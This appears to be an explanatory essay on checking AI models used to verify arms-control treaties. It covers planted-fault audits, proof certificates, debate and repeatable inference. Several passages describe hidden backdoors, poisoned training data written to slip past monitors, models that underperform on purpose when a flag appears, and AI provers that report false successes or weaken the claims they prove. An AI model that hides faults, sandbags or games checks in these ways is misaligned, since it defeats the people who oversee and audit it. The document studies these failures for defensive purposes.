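So two of the best-known teams have turned away from the project that most resembled drawing a circuit diagram, which makes it less likely that anyone will be able to authenticate a large verifier as Kütt and Glaser would authenticate a 6502. But Lindsey's reasons also make the tools look more necessary. People who read only what a model writes will miss more, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

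Lindsey's team also investigates real incidents to find out why a model did something wrong. The tools seem well suited to this. Goel and colleagues also started from a known fault, as did the researchers who traced the Russian replies. The team might be equally useful after a treaty verifier gave a wrong verdict, provided that someone discovered the error.

Anthropic could reach Amodei's goal. The tools already contribute to its audits before release, and the field is small enough to have room to grow. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that it employs the equivalent of 100 to 200 people full-time. But even if Anthropic can detect most problems by 2027, that will not be enough for a treaty. Detecting most problems is a good result when faults are accidental, but a hostile designer would deliberately choose a fault that the tools miss. Nanda's view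 therefore fits the evidence better for treaty verification.

### When a rival built the model

The two sides can conclusively check whether they hold the same model. Each computes a hash of its copy of the weights, and if the hashes match, the copies are identical down to the last bit.

An inspector can keep a copy of the model's weights at home and study it for years, which is an advantage over hardware. Two warhead detectors built to the same design can differ, and one that has measured secret information cannot leave the host's site. What the inspector learns from studying its copy also applies to the copy at the host's site, as long as the parties can confirm that the site is running the same weights.

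Matching hashes prove only that two copies of a model are identical, and two copies of a rigged model would also match. Inspectors who receive the weights have the model but no explanation of how it works, like someone who has a 6502 microprocessor without its circuit diagram.

A government that hands over the weights of an advanced model also gives away the model's capability. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. It could do so partly because the early versions, by contrast, were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about weapons. The parties could use a model whose weights are already public, if one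 is good enough for the task.

The harder problem is that the researchers in every audit described above had no stake in keeping the fault hidden. A state that controlled a model's entire training and could rehearse against the published tools would probably hide a fault better than they did. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that the faults they planted may have been unusually easy to find, because they added each one in a short extra round of training, which tends to leave readable traces.

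Some of the tools could also come from the host. An inspector who borrows the host's probes or labelled features learns what the host wants to show. The tool that describes activations starts as two copies of the model under study, so it starts with any fault the host has put in that model. When an AI agent conducts the audit, the agent becomes part of the trusted computing base, and if it is as opaque as the verifier, the inspector has a second model to check.

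Finding nothing is some evidence that there is nothing to find. How much depends on how often the auditors find faults that are there. The earlier example began with a 10 percent suspicion of a planted switch and supposed that experts would find one half the time. AuditBench gives measured rates to put in place of that guess:

| Share of planted faults that auditors find | Suspicion after an audit that finds nothing |
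|---|---|
| 22% (average for the hardest AuditBench models) | 8.0% |
| 50% (the earlier guess) | 5.3% |
| 58% (best tool over all the models) | 4.5% |
| 91% | 1.0% |

At the rate for the hardest models, a clean audit hardly changes the inspector's belief about whether the model has a fault. Every row also depends on the host's fault being no harder to find than the planted ones.

### Trials with planted faults

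An inspector can measure how reliably an audit detects faults in a particular verifier. One team plants different faults in some copies of the model and leaves other copies unchanged. A second team, using tools built by its own side, then tries to identify which copies have faults. By the rule of three, if the second team finds all of 30 planted faults, it can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 10 percent of faults of that type. The unchanged copies show how often it raises false alarms.

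The host's engineers could plant some of the faults, since they may know the model best. An honest host has a reason to make the faults hard to find, because the inspector will trust the verifier more if its auditors pass a hard test, but a dishonest host would supply easy faults and keep its best method for later. The inspector cannot tell whether the host is honest, so it should be somewhat suspicious of a high success rate on the host's faults and rely more on faults planted by its own people.

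Rivals have tested each other's equipment or models before. The United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI assessed the alignment of each other's models at the same time, though companies, unlike rival states, could discuss their findings afterwards without risking war. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now lists adversarial auditing as one of its three main methods, alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

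Joint trials would show each government how well the other can hide and detect faults, which is useful knowledge for sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues list exposing sensitive information among the main risks of cooperating on AI safety, but they find that research on verification mechanisms is one of the areas best suited to cooperation.

After such a trial, an auditor could certify to a rival that a named team, using listed tools, found all 30 planted faults of certain kinds, raised no alarm on the clean copies, and found no faults in the verifier itself. The rival holds the same weights and can repeat the work. The certificate would not cover kinds of fault that nobody planted.

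An inspector who can't find a fault might try to train it away. The research digest describes an experiment on models that deliberately performed badly when their instructions contained a certain flag. A second team retrained them, using much weaker models to supply examples and grade the results, and recovered 86 to 99 percent of their ability. The method recovered far less from a model that could tell when it was being trained. Retraining under a treaty would also raise a problem seen with warhead detectors, where each side wants to be the last to examine the device. The host would suspect the inspector of planting a fault during the retraining, and would want to retrain the model again.

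### Training a verifier together from inspected data

The two governments could build a model together instead of searching a finished one for faults. They would agree on the training program, the random starting weights and every document in the training data, and exchange hashes of all three. If either side could then repeat the training run and get the same model, neither could secretly alter the weights afterwards. A cheater would have to hide any tampering in the material that both sides had inspected. Bucknall and colleagues mention backdoors as a risk of developing systems jointly.

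People could not read all the training data. At 250 words a minute without a break, one person would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words, and large models train on more than that. The two sides would have to screen most of it with AI models.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested this kind of screening. They had Claude write training examples meant to make a small model misaligned without triggering a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses, and given enough attempts, it succeeded. The researchers note that the test was deliberately one-sided, because Claude could practise against the monitor, and that screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. But screening under a treaty would be one-sided in the same way, because both governments would have to approve the screening program and so would each have a copy to practise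 on.

Screening documents one at a time can also miss data that is harmful only in combination. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found in small models that examples with little effect by themselves can create a hidden backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting examples. Two governments that each inspected only the other's contribution could therefore both approve data that is dangerous once combined. They would need to test the whole collection, for example by training small models on it and auditing those.

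Methods for examining whole sets of training data are starting to appear. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report one that can identify a planted trait even when the signal is spread thinly across many documents. They developed it on a testbed with both poisoned and clean versions of the data, but negotiators would have no version they knew to be clean.

The governments could make inspection easier by training the model on much less data and letting either side remove any document it distrusted. A model trained on a few million inspected pages might learn to classify power readings or recognise common types of log file. It would probably be much worse than a large model at working out what an unfamiliar program is for, because large models get that ability from training on far more text than anyone has time to read.

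## Capable AI whose answers a simple program can check

Two governments can use a model that neither understands if they can check each of its answers. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It may take an hour to solve a hard Sudoku puzzle but only a minute to confirm that no digit repeats in any row, column or box, and the person checking doesn't need to know who filled in the grid or how.

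A certificate is extra output that lets a simple program check a model's answer. The model can be arbitrarily large and opaque, because a correct checker will reject a false answer even from a rigged model. Only the checker has to be simple enough for both sides to examine.

### An example worked by hand

Suppose a program has to decide whether six sites, A to F, can be divided into a red group and a blue group so that no cable joins two sites of the same colour. The cables are A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and A–F. The program answers yes and gives as its certificate a colouring with A, C and E red and B, D and F blue. The checker goes through the five cables, finds that each has one red end and one blue end, and accepts the answer.

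If a cable is added between A and E, the program answers that no colouring works. Going through all 64 colourings would prove this, but the number doubles with every extra site. A much shorter certificate is the loop A–B–C–D–E–A. Colours have to alternate around a loop, and this one has five cables, so if A is red, following the loop back to A requires it to be blue as well. The checker only has to confirm that the loop's cables exist and that their number is odd.

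*Graph colouring algorithms* (2015) gives a method for finding the loop. The program colours A red, its neighbours B, E and F blue, and their neighbours C and D red, recording which site led it to each new one. The cable C–D now joins two red sites. Tracing C back through B to A, and D back through E to A, produces the loop.

A rigged program could output an invalid colouring or a loop that doesn't exist, but the checker would reject either. The program could also give no answer.

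A certifying algorithm is a program that supplies such evidence with every answer. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) defines it as a program that takes an input and returns an answer and a certificate. The checker must correctly test whether the input, answer and certificate meet a stated condition, and someone must prove that the answer is right whenever they do.

That proof is easy for the odd loop but not always. Suppose a program has to form as many pairs as possible from a group in which only certain people will work together. As a certificate, it gives everyone a number. Any two people willing to work together must include someone numbered 1, or must share a number that is 2 or higher. The group then cannot form more pairs than

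*n*₁ + ⌊*n*₂/2⌋ + ⌊*n*₃/2⌋ + …

where *nᵢ* is how many people have the number *i*, and the brackets mean rounding down. Each person numbered 1 can be in only one pair, and seven people who share a higher number can form at most three pairs among themselves. If the program's answer reaches this limit, no larger answer exists. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) goes a step further and formally proves that a checker for this problem is correct.

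### Proof-carrying code and solver logs

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to software from untrusted suppliers. In their scheme, proof-carrying code, an operating system publishes safety rules, such as a ban on programs writing outside their own memory. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it follows the rules. The system works out from the program what the proof must establish, checks the proof, and only then runs the program. Necula and Lee tested this on small network traffic filters. Checking took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran without further supervision. Andrew Appel and colleagues later reduced everything a user had to trust in such a system, including the safety rules, to less than 2,700 lines of code.

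An inspector could similarly ask for a proof that a warhead detector's program shows a green light only when the measured counts match the template. The proof would not cover the chip running the program.

Logic solvers produce another kind of certificate. These programs look for a way to satisfy a long list of conditions, and engineers use them to check chip designs, among other things. For example, these four conditions can't all be met: "*x* or *y*", "*x* or not *y*", "not *x* or *z*", and "not *x* or not *z*". A solver can prove this in a two-line log. The first line is "*x* is true", because if *x* were false, the first two conditions would make *y* both true and false. The second line is "contradiction", because if *x* is true, the other two conditions make *z* both true and false. The checker confirms that each line follows from the conditions and any earlier lines, without having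 to search for a solution.

These logs can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether the whole numbers could be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all had the same colour. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, and the certificate is a list of 7,824 colours. Including 7,825 makes it impossible, and the log that proves this took up about 200 terabytes. Checking a log can take about as long as the original search, so a log makes an answer trustworthy but may not save time.

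### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant can check an argument about anything that people can state in mathematics. Users write definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. Most of the software helps them fill in missing steps, but a small core, the kernel, checks every step against basic rules of logic. The software will therefore accept an invalid proof only if the kernel is faulty, though a mistake elsewhere can block a valid one.

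HOL Light's kernel has only about 400 lines of code, and a checker for another system, Metamath, takes about 350 lines of Python. Most recent AI work uses Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq), which have richer logics and much larger kernels.

Kernels do have faults. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. In one case, a fast calculation routine mishandled definitions with more than 255 alternatives. Anyone who wrote such a definition could prove a contradiction, and from that they could prove any statement.

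Mathematicians rarely run into such faults by accident, but a government that wanted to forge a proof would look for them. The other government can protect itself with fairly little effort by checking the proof at home with a kernel that its own engineers wrote. A forged proof would then have to exploit a fault in that kernel too. Mario Carneiro has written a second kernel for Lean that runs only 20 to 50 percent slower than the original. Unlike a warhead detector, a certificate is a file, so if it contains no secrets, neither side needs to examine the other's equipment.

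### What AI had proved by late 2026

Writing formal proofs used to take experts years, so few people did it for ordinary software. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to change this. He argued that it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. Three projects from the following year support him.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, experts checked it for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took another year to repair. The formal version has 13 million lines, and no person is likely to read them all, but readers can rely on it if they trust three standard axioms and Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof.

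*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind proved several security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging service Signal. These include forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe even if someone later steals a key.

The third project is the most relevant to inspection software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with a company called Theorem to produce proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had tests that fed these libraries random data to see whether they crashed. Anthropic turned the tests into formal specifications, and Claude wrote the proofs. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's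 *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

| Subject | Length of the AI's proof | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | Lean's kernel, three axioms, a one-line statement |
| Signal | 6.5 million lines | Lean's kernel, 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for machine code |
| 123 libraries | 180 million lines | Rocq's kernel, models of a processor and of Linux, the translated tests |

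The library proofs cover 239 of these tests. For each one, Claude proved that the compiled program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply only when the program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor.

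A library can meet this standard and still give wrong answers. If a program for unpacking files returned the wrong file without crashing, the proof would still hold unless the original test checked the contents. The proofs also don't cover functions that the tests never call, other kinds of processor, or flaws in a real chip that aren't in the model. Claude also patched bugs, so some proofs apply only to the repaired version.

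Within those limits, the proofs rule out faults that random tests would miss, such as a crash triggered by a secret 64-bit string. OpenNET reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that the original tests had not found.

The proofs also cover compiled machine code, which addresses the Russian experts' complaint about the undocumented compilers behind CIVET. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a proof about the machine code removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. Leip's company, Zellic, sells security reviews, and its proof covers a program for x86, the processor family in most desktop computers.

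Treaty partners might therefore accept inspection software longer than the 4,000-byte program in IBX II if it came with a proof. They would still want a simple chip to run it on.

### How a prover can cheat without fooling the kernel

A kernel checks that a proof's conclusion follows from its axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. A host could define "compliant" so that everything qualifies, or add an axiom stating that its data centre is compliant. The kernel would accept the resulting proof in both cases.

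AI systems already take such shortcuts without hostile intent. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that wrote proofs for two cryptographic libraries and sometimes reported false successes. The researchers added automatic checks that reject any change that weakens the claim being proved, enlarges the trusted base or breaks another part of the library. They acknowledge that these checks stop only the kinds of cheating the researchers thought of. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) uses similar checks around Coq, including a ban on the commands that let a user skip a proof.

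The two governments should therefore agree on the statement, the definitions and the permitted axioms before anyone starts the proof. Afterwards a program can confirm that none of them has changed. Anthropic did this for Fermat's Last Theorem by comparing the statement with the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

For real systems, the list of assumptions can be long. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a Lean verification of SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The developers had assumed, among other things, that they had translated the official RISC-V specification correctly, that memory behaved consistently, and that certain lookup tables were right. An inspector would need the same kind of list for a treaty verifier and would have to read it line by line.

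### Violations usually have certificates and compliance does not

*GraphTrials* (2024) shows that "yes" and "no" answers can need very different evidence. Its example is the well-known puzzle of whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. The certificate for a "yes" is the route itself, but nobody knows of a certificate for a "no" that is easy to check in general.

Treaty verification has the same problem. If a verifier reports an undeclared missile silo, it can give the coordinates, and a person can look at the image. If it reports a banned training run, it can name the file and the lines that describe the run. But if it reports that a country has no undeclared silos, an inspector would have to search the whole country again to check.

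Certificates therefore protect much better against false alarms than against missed violations. A host can rig a verifier to leave one missile base out of its reports while still reporting every other violation truthfully and with perfect evidence.

Using several verifiers, including one the inspector built, is a partial remedy, because a certificate's validity doesn't depend on which verifier found it. A violation then goes unnoticed only if every verifier fails to find or report it. But this works only where the inspector's own model has access to the evidence. Both sides have access to satellite images, but usually not to a data centre's code.

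Secrecy is another difficulty, because the lines of code that prove a violation may also contain something the host is entitled to hide. Rowstron's auditor gives only one-word answers, so it cannot hand over a certificate. A treaty could let it release one short passage when it reports a violation, perhaps to a joint commission first. The host would then have to accept that a false alarm might expose a secret unrelated to any violation.

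### Declared inventories and the Warhead Passport

A treaty can also require a country to declare every warhead it owns, so that any warhead found without a matching declaration is a violation. People can check for a matching declaration more easily than they can determine whether the country has any forbidden warheads.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes such a system for the United States and Russia. Each warhead has a confidential "passport", and the host adds an entry whenever it moves, services or dismantles the weapon. Each entry records the time, location, status, parts, operation and staff involved. It also includes a hash of the previous entry, so the host cannot change earlier entries without being detected.

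The host sends the inspector a commitment instead of the entry itself. To make it, the host commits to each field separately, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps hashing the new results in pairs until one short string is left. At first, the inspector has only this string and cannot tell how many warheads the entries describe. The host can later reveal a single field along with a few of the intermediate hashes, which let the inspector recompute the string without seeing the other fields.

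With every commitment, the host sends a compact zero-knowledge proof that the hidden entry follows the treaty's rules. On a rented cloud computer, producing the proof took about 33 minutes on average, after more than four minutes of preparation. Checking it took about 23 thousandths of a second. Perry and Zhukov consider a treaty with 10,000 updates a day, which would require about 260 such computers if each made one proof at a time. A nuclear power could easily afford that.

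Neither country trusts the other's cryptographic standards, so the system applies both an American hash function and a Russian one to each entry and places the two outputs side by side. A host would have to break both functions to substitute a different entry later. The arrangement protects secrecy less well, because if either function had a hidden way to work back from its output to the input, that output alone could reveal the entry.

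The proofs also depend on public numbers that someone must create at the start. In the proof system that Perry and Zhukov chose, a party that secretly kept the random values used to generate those numbers could forge proofs. The usual solution is for the parties to generate the numbers together. The proofs are then safe as long as one party destroys its share, so each of two rivals needs to trust only itself.

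Random challenges then test whether the entries are true. At agreed intervals, the inspector picks some old commitments at random and asks the host to reveal certain fields, such as location and operation. Suppose 2 percent of the entries give a false location. If the inspector opens 150 and can compare every one with satellite images or a visit, the chance of finding at least one false entry is about 95 percent. If the inspector can compare only 15 of the 150 with such evidence, the chance drops to 26 percent.

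Opening more entries will never help an inspector find a warhead that never had a passport, because it has no entry. Perry and Zhukov expect the two governments' existing inventory databases to supply honest data. They argue that keeping a false second database would be risky, because a state that loses track of its warheads could have them stolen, and foreign intelligence might notice the inconsistencies.

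That argument is more convincing for large frauds than for small ones. A host could keep one accurate database, so that its own staff knew where every weapon was, and not send commitments for thirty of its warheads. To catch it, the inspector would still need to see one of the thirty, for example during a visit or on a truck, and ask for the entry that placed it there. The host could not invent that entry afterwards, because it would have to have committed to it already. The passport therefore makes a chance discovery far more damaging, but someone still has to make it. Perry and Zhukov accept that their system would need inspections and other monitoring alongside it.

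### A treaty clause in formal terms

A zero-knowledge proof can only show that an entry follows rules written as exact conditions. With help from retired Pentagon staff, Perry and Zhukov's team drew up realistic examples of such rules. One aim of a treaty might be that a warhead in transit goes straight to its declared destination. Their formal version limits the travel time. If a warhead moves from place *a* to a different place *b*, leaving at time *t*₁ and arriving at *t*₂, then

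*L*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *t*₂ − *t*₁ ≤ *U*(*a*, *b*)

where *L* and *U* are the shortest and longest times the treaty allows for that journey. If the warhead ends up where it started, any travel time is valid.

In one example, a train from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-na-Amure must take between 72 and 80 hours. A train that could make the trip in 72 hours could stop at a secret site for seven hours and still comply. Under the rule for round trips, a truck could leave a base, spend a month somewhere forbidden and return. In both cases the proof would be valid, even though the host had done what the clause was meant to prevent.

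An honest host can also fail to satisfy the formal rule. Perry and Zhukov imagine a blizzard that delays the train by 24 hours. Russia cannot then prove that it met the time limit, so it marks the entry as an exception and explains why. The United States either accepts the explanation or takes it to a joint commission. Either way, people again have to judge a claim they can't check by computation.

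Negotiators could tighten both rules once they noticed the problem. They could also ask an AI model to search for histories that satisfy the formal rules but defeat the treaty's purpose. Each history the model found would be its own certificate, because negotiators could read it and see the loophole. Here too, a search that found nothing would be only weak evidence that no loopholes remain.

Software engineers face the same gap. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification and choosing the assumptions become the bottleneck. Their company earns money from this kind of work, but researchers with no such stake report similar limits. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software that AI agents wrote and formally verified, reports errors that the proof tool could not detect. Only test data, trials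 with other software, and people reading the specifications revealed them. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) recommends keeping what the kernel has checked separate from the assumptions needed to apply it to a real system.

A formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem can closely match its intended meaning because it needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. For Signal, it took 26,000 lines to describe the software's guarantees and the processor. A rule against using computers "to develop weapons" would need a formal definition of a weapons programme, which nobody has.

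### Interactive proofs

Some claims that lack a short certificate become checkable if the checker can ask questions. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave an example in which a powerful but untrusted party claims that no renaming of the points would turn one network into another. Nobody at the time knew a short certificate for this claim.

The checker secretly picks one of the two networks, renames its points at random, and asks the powerful party which network it picked. The powerful party can always tell if the networks are different, but if they are the same apart from the names, it can only guess and will be wrong half the time. After 20 rounds, a false claim has less than one chance in a million of passing. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that this approach works for a very wide range of mathematical questions, including many claims that something does not exist.

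Such proofs could help with negative statements about data the host has already committed to, such as "none of these files contains a certain program". They cannot show that a country has no undeclared data centres, because questioning cannot supply evidence about places that neither party has included in the data. Interactive proofs also need an exact formal question, so they do not help with judgements about purpose.

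### Debate between models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to extend this kind of checking to informal questions. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which one wins. Training rewards each model for winning. A long argument may contain thousands of steps, but the judge has to examine only the one that the opposing model disputes. The hope is that lies will be harder to defend than the truth.

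Debate addresses the silent verifier directly. If one model reports that a data centre has complied, the opposing model has an incentive to find any log entry that suggests otherwise. Under a treaty, each government would want to supply one of the debaters, because two models from the same builder might collude to overlook the same thing. The inspector's debater would also need access to the host's files, probably inside an enclave like Rowstron's.

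Experiments with debate have given mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a simple program marked the genuine quotations. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 percent, and that of weaker models serving as judges from 48 to 76 percent. Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate helped model judges when the debaters had information the judge lacked. When both had the same information, debate did not reliably beat asking the judge directly.

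A treaty verifier is in the more favourable position, because the debaters would see files that the judge could not. Even so, an error rate of 12 percent would mean about 360 wrong verdicts in 3,000. The trials also used short fiction, and the debaters were models from 2024. Today's stronger models might find more flaws in each other's arguments, or they might be more persuasive when wrong.

Beth Barnes and Christiano had already described a more basic problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake without knowing where the mistake is. The honest opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to find the mistake. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which one model must state how likely each step is to be true. They proved that honest play can win without excessive computation, but only for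 arguments whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

### Training models to give checkable answers

In ordinary training, developers may reward a model only for correct answers, which can make its reasoning harder to follow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging solutions from a model trained this way.

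They tried to correct this with prover-verifier training on school mathematics problems. Here "verifier" means a small model that checks solutions. A larger model sometimes had to produce correct solutions that the small model would accept, and sometimes wrong solutions that would fool it. The researchers then retrained the small model on both kinds of solution and repeated the process for several rounds.

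The small model became harder to fool, and people found the honest solutions easier to judge. But people also became worse at spotting mistakes in the deliberately misleading solutions. A company can deal with this by releasing only the model trained to be helpful, but an inspector can't control which model a rival uses. The rival could train a misleading model by the same method and send its answers as evidence.

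The small model is also a much weaker safeguard than a proof kernel. It learned from examples what a convincing solution looks like, so a host with a copy could test false answers on it until one passed. A 400-line kernel gives the host far less to exploit, but it can only check answers to questions that someone has stated formally.

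## Repeating and proving the verifier's computation

A proof kernel cannot decide whether engineers wrote a program for weapons work, so two governments may want a large model to judge questions like that. They can check that the judgement came from the model they agreed on, even though they can't check it step by step. Each side holds a copy of the weights. If both run the model on the same evidence and get outputs that match bit for bit, neither can have altered the verdict, and the inspector no longer has to trust the host's chips or technicians.

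*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service built on this idea. The company running the model publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer, and for a set period anyone can demand a rerun. Every rerun should give the same bytes, so one honest rerun is enough to expose a false answer. But the service has to fix the chip type, driver and software for each request, because otherwise honest reruns would differ too.

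### Why the same model gives different bits

Computers round, and the order of addition determines what they round. Double precision, the usual number format in scientific work, keeps 53 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, but just above that only the even ones. Adding 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and 1 in two different orders gives

(10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + ((−10¹⁶) + 1) = 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶) = 0

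In the second line, −10¹⁶ + 1 is an odd number that the format can't represent, so the computer rounds it back to −10¹⁶.

AI models usually work with far fewer digits, so they round much more. Each number a layer produces is typically a sum of thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU) divides the sum into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and combines the totals. Dividing the sum into different blocks changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the result.

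A server normally processes requests in batches, and its software picks the blocks partly by batch size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as the main reason identical requests can get different answers. Many engineers had blamed parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025) quotes the company's finding that the problem also affects servers without GPUs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that the number of neighbouring requests often affected the result but their contents never did.

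The computation's exact result also depends on the hardware. Nvidia's A100 chip adds eight products at a time to a running total, and other generations group them differently. Chips also approximate functions such as exponentials in their own ways.

These differences are tiny, but a model chooses each token by comparing scores. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. The model was set to always take the top-scoring token, so none of the variation came from deliberate randomness.

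If a treaty verifier varied like this, a cheating host could report "compliant" and blame the rounding when the inspector's rerun gave "violation".

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The easiest way to make a treaty verifier's results repeatable is to judge one case at a time, on one type of chip, with one version of the software. Cankaya ran unmodified software from two popular packages and got bit-for-bit identical results whenever these conditions stayed the same. The exceptions were a few models with heavily compressed weights, whose software let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Gond, Kamath and colleagues note in *LLM-42* that giving up flexible batching makes a server much less efficient. That is a serious drawback for a company with millions of customers, but not for an inspectorate that needs a few verdicts a month.

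Efficiency matters more if inspectors also want to rerun samples of the host's own AI work, because then the whole data centre's computation has to be repeatable. Thinking Machines wrote "batch-invariant kernels" to make results repeatable. These are small GPU programs (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant) that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary, reports that all 1,000 replies were identical when these kernels were used.

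Making inference repeatable lengthened a complete test run by 62 percent, from 26 seconds to 42, according to the extracts in mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The often-quoted figure of 20 percent covers only matrix multiplication. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent with an improved version. In one of its tests, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in repeatable mode. The tests used an 8-billion-parameter model, and the method did not yet work when more than two chips shared a layer. DeepSeek has since built batch-invariant kernels for its much larger V4 model and claims minimal overhead, according to Cankaya.

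A more thorough solution is to use only whole numbers, which give the same total in any order, provided the format has room for them. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes software that runs a model this way. A small language model gave identical output on an Apple laptop and an AMD server, whose processors use different instruction sets. Karim also divided a 106-billion-parameter model among three machines, none of which had enough memory for all of it. Their answer, "The capital of France is Paris.", matched bit for bit the answer from a single machine that loaded the model piece by piece. The distributed run took more than ten minutes to process a 21-token prompt and generate a seven-token answer.

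Karim's method still depends on batching, because it scales each group of numbers by the largest one in the group, and a different batch can have a different largest number. It also has no protocol yet for handling a dishonest server. Karim's company sells services based on the software, but the paper discloses both limits.

An integer version is also a slightly different model. In one of Karim's tests, it chose the same next token as the original at 509 of 512 positions. The other three were near-ties, as a borderline verdict would be. The two governments would therefore have to test and audit the integer version itself.

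Many systems also pick tokens partly by chance, using a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same choices. Suppose a verifier would answer "violation" with nine seeds out of ten. A host allowed to choose the seed would need about ten tries on average to find one that gives "compliant", and the inspector's rerun with that seed would confirm the answer. The parties can prevent this by having the system always pick the top-scoring token. Alternatively, each can commit to a random number before seeing the other's, and they can add the two to make the seed.

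### Rounding errors that identify the machine

Cankaya, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses rounding errors as evidence. The host keeps using its ordinary fast software and records the chip type, the exact weights, how it split the model across several chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, so the host has little extra to record.

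The inspector doesn't need the same chips to repeat the computation. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs. For the A100, it aligns the products in each group with the largest one, keeps 26 binary digits and drops the rest, as the chip does. For exponentials, Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through a real chip and stored the results in a table.

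Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. In one attention block processing 4,000 tokens, the emulator matched all 71 million intermediate numbers compared. Other parts of the model matched on four types of chip, except for very short texts on the H100, where Nvidia's library sometimes switches to a secret routine. Cankaya checked the complete model only on the A100. The emulator doesn't cover training, other makers' chips or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most leading models.

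An inspector can also use the exact bits to tell what kind of machine did the work. Different versions of the H100 gave identical results, but chips of different generations did not. If a host secretly adds another job to a batch, the rounding in the declared jobs will usually change, so the inspector's rerun won't match.

But a hidden job would not have left this trace when the model was reading texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, because batch size then had no effect on the bits. Batch-invariant kernels remove the trace completely. The software that makes answers easiest to repeat therefore also makes some hidden work harder to detect. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require software whose rounding depends on whatever the inspectors want to know.

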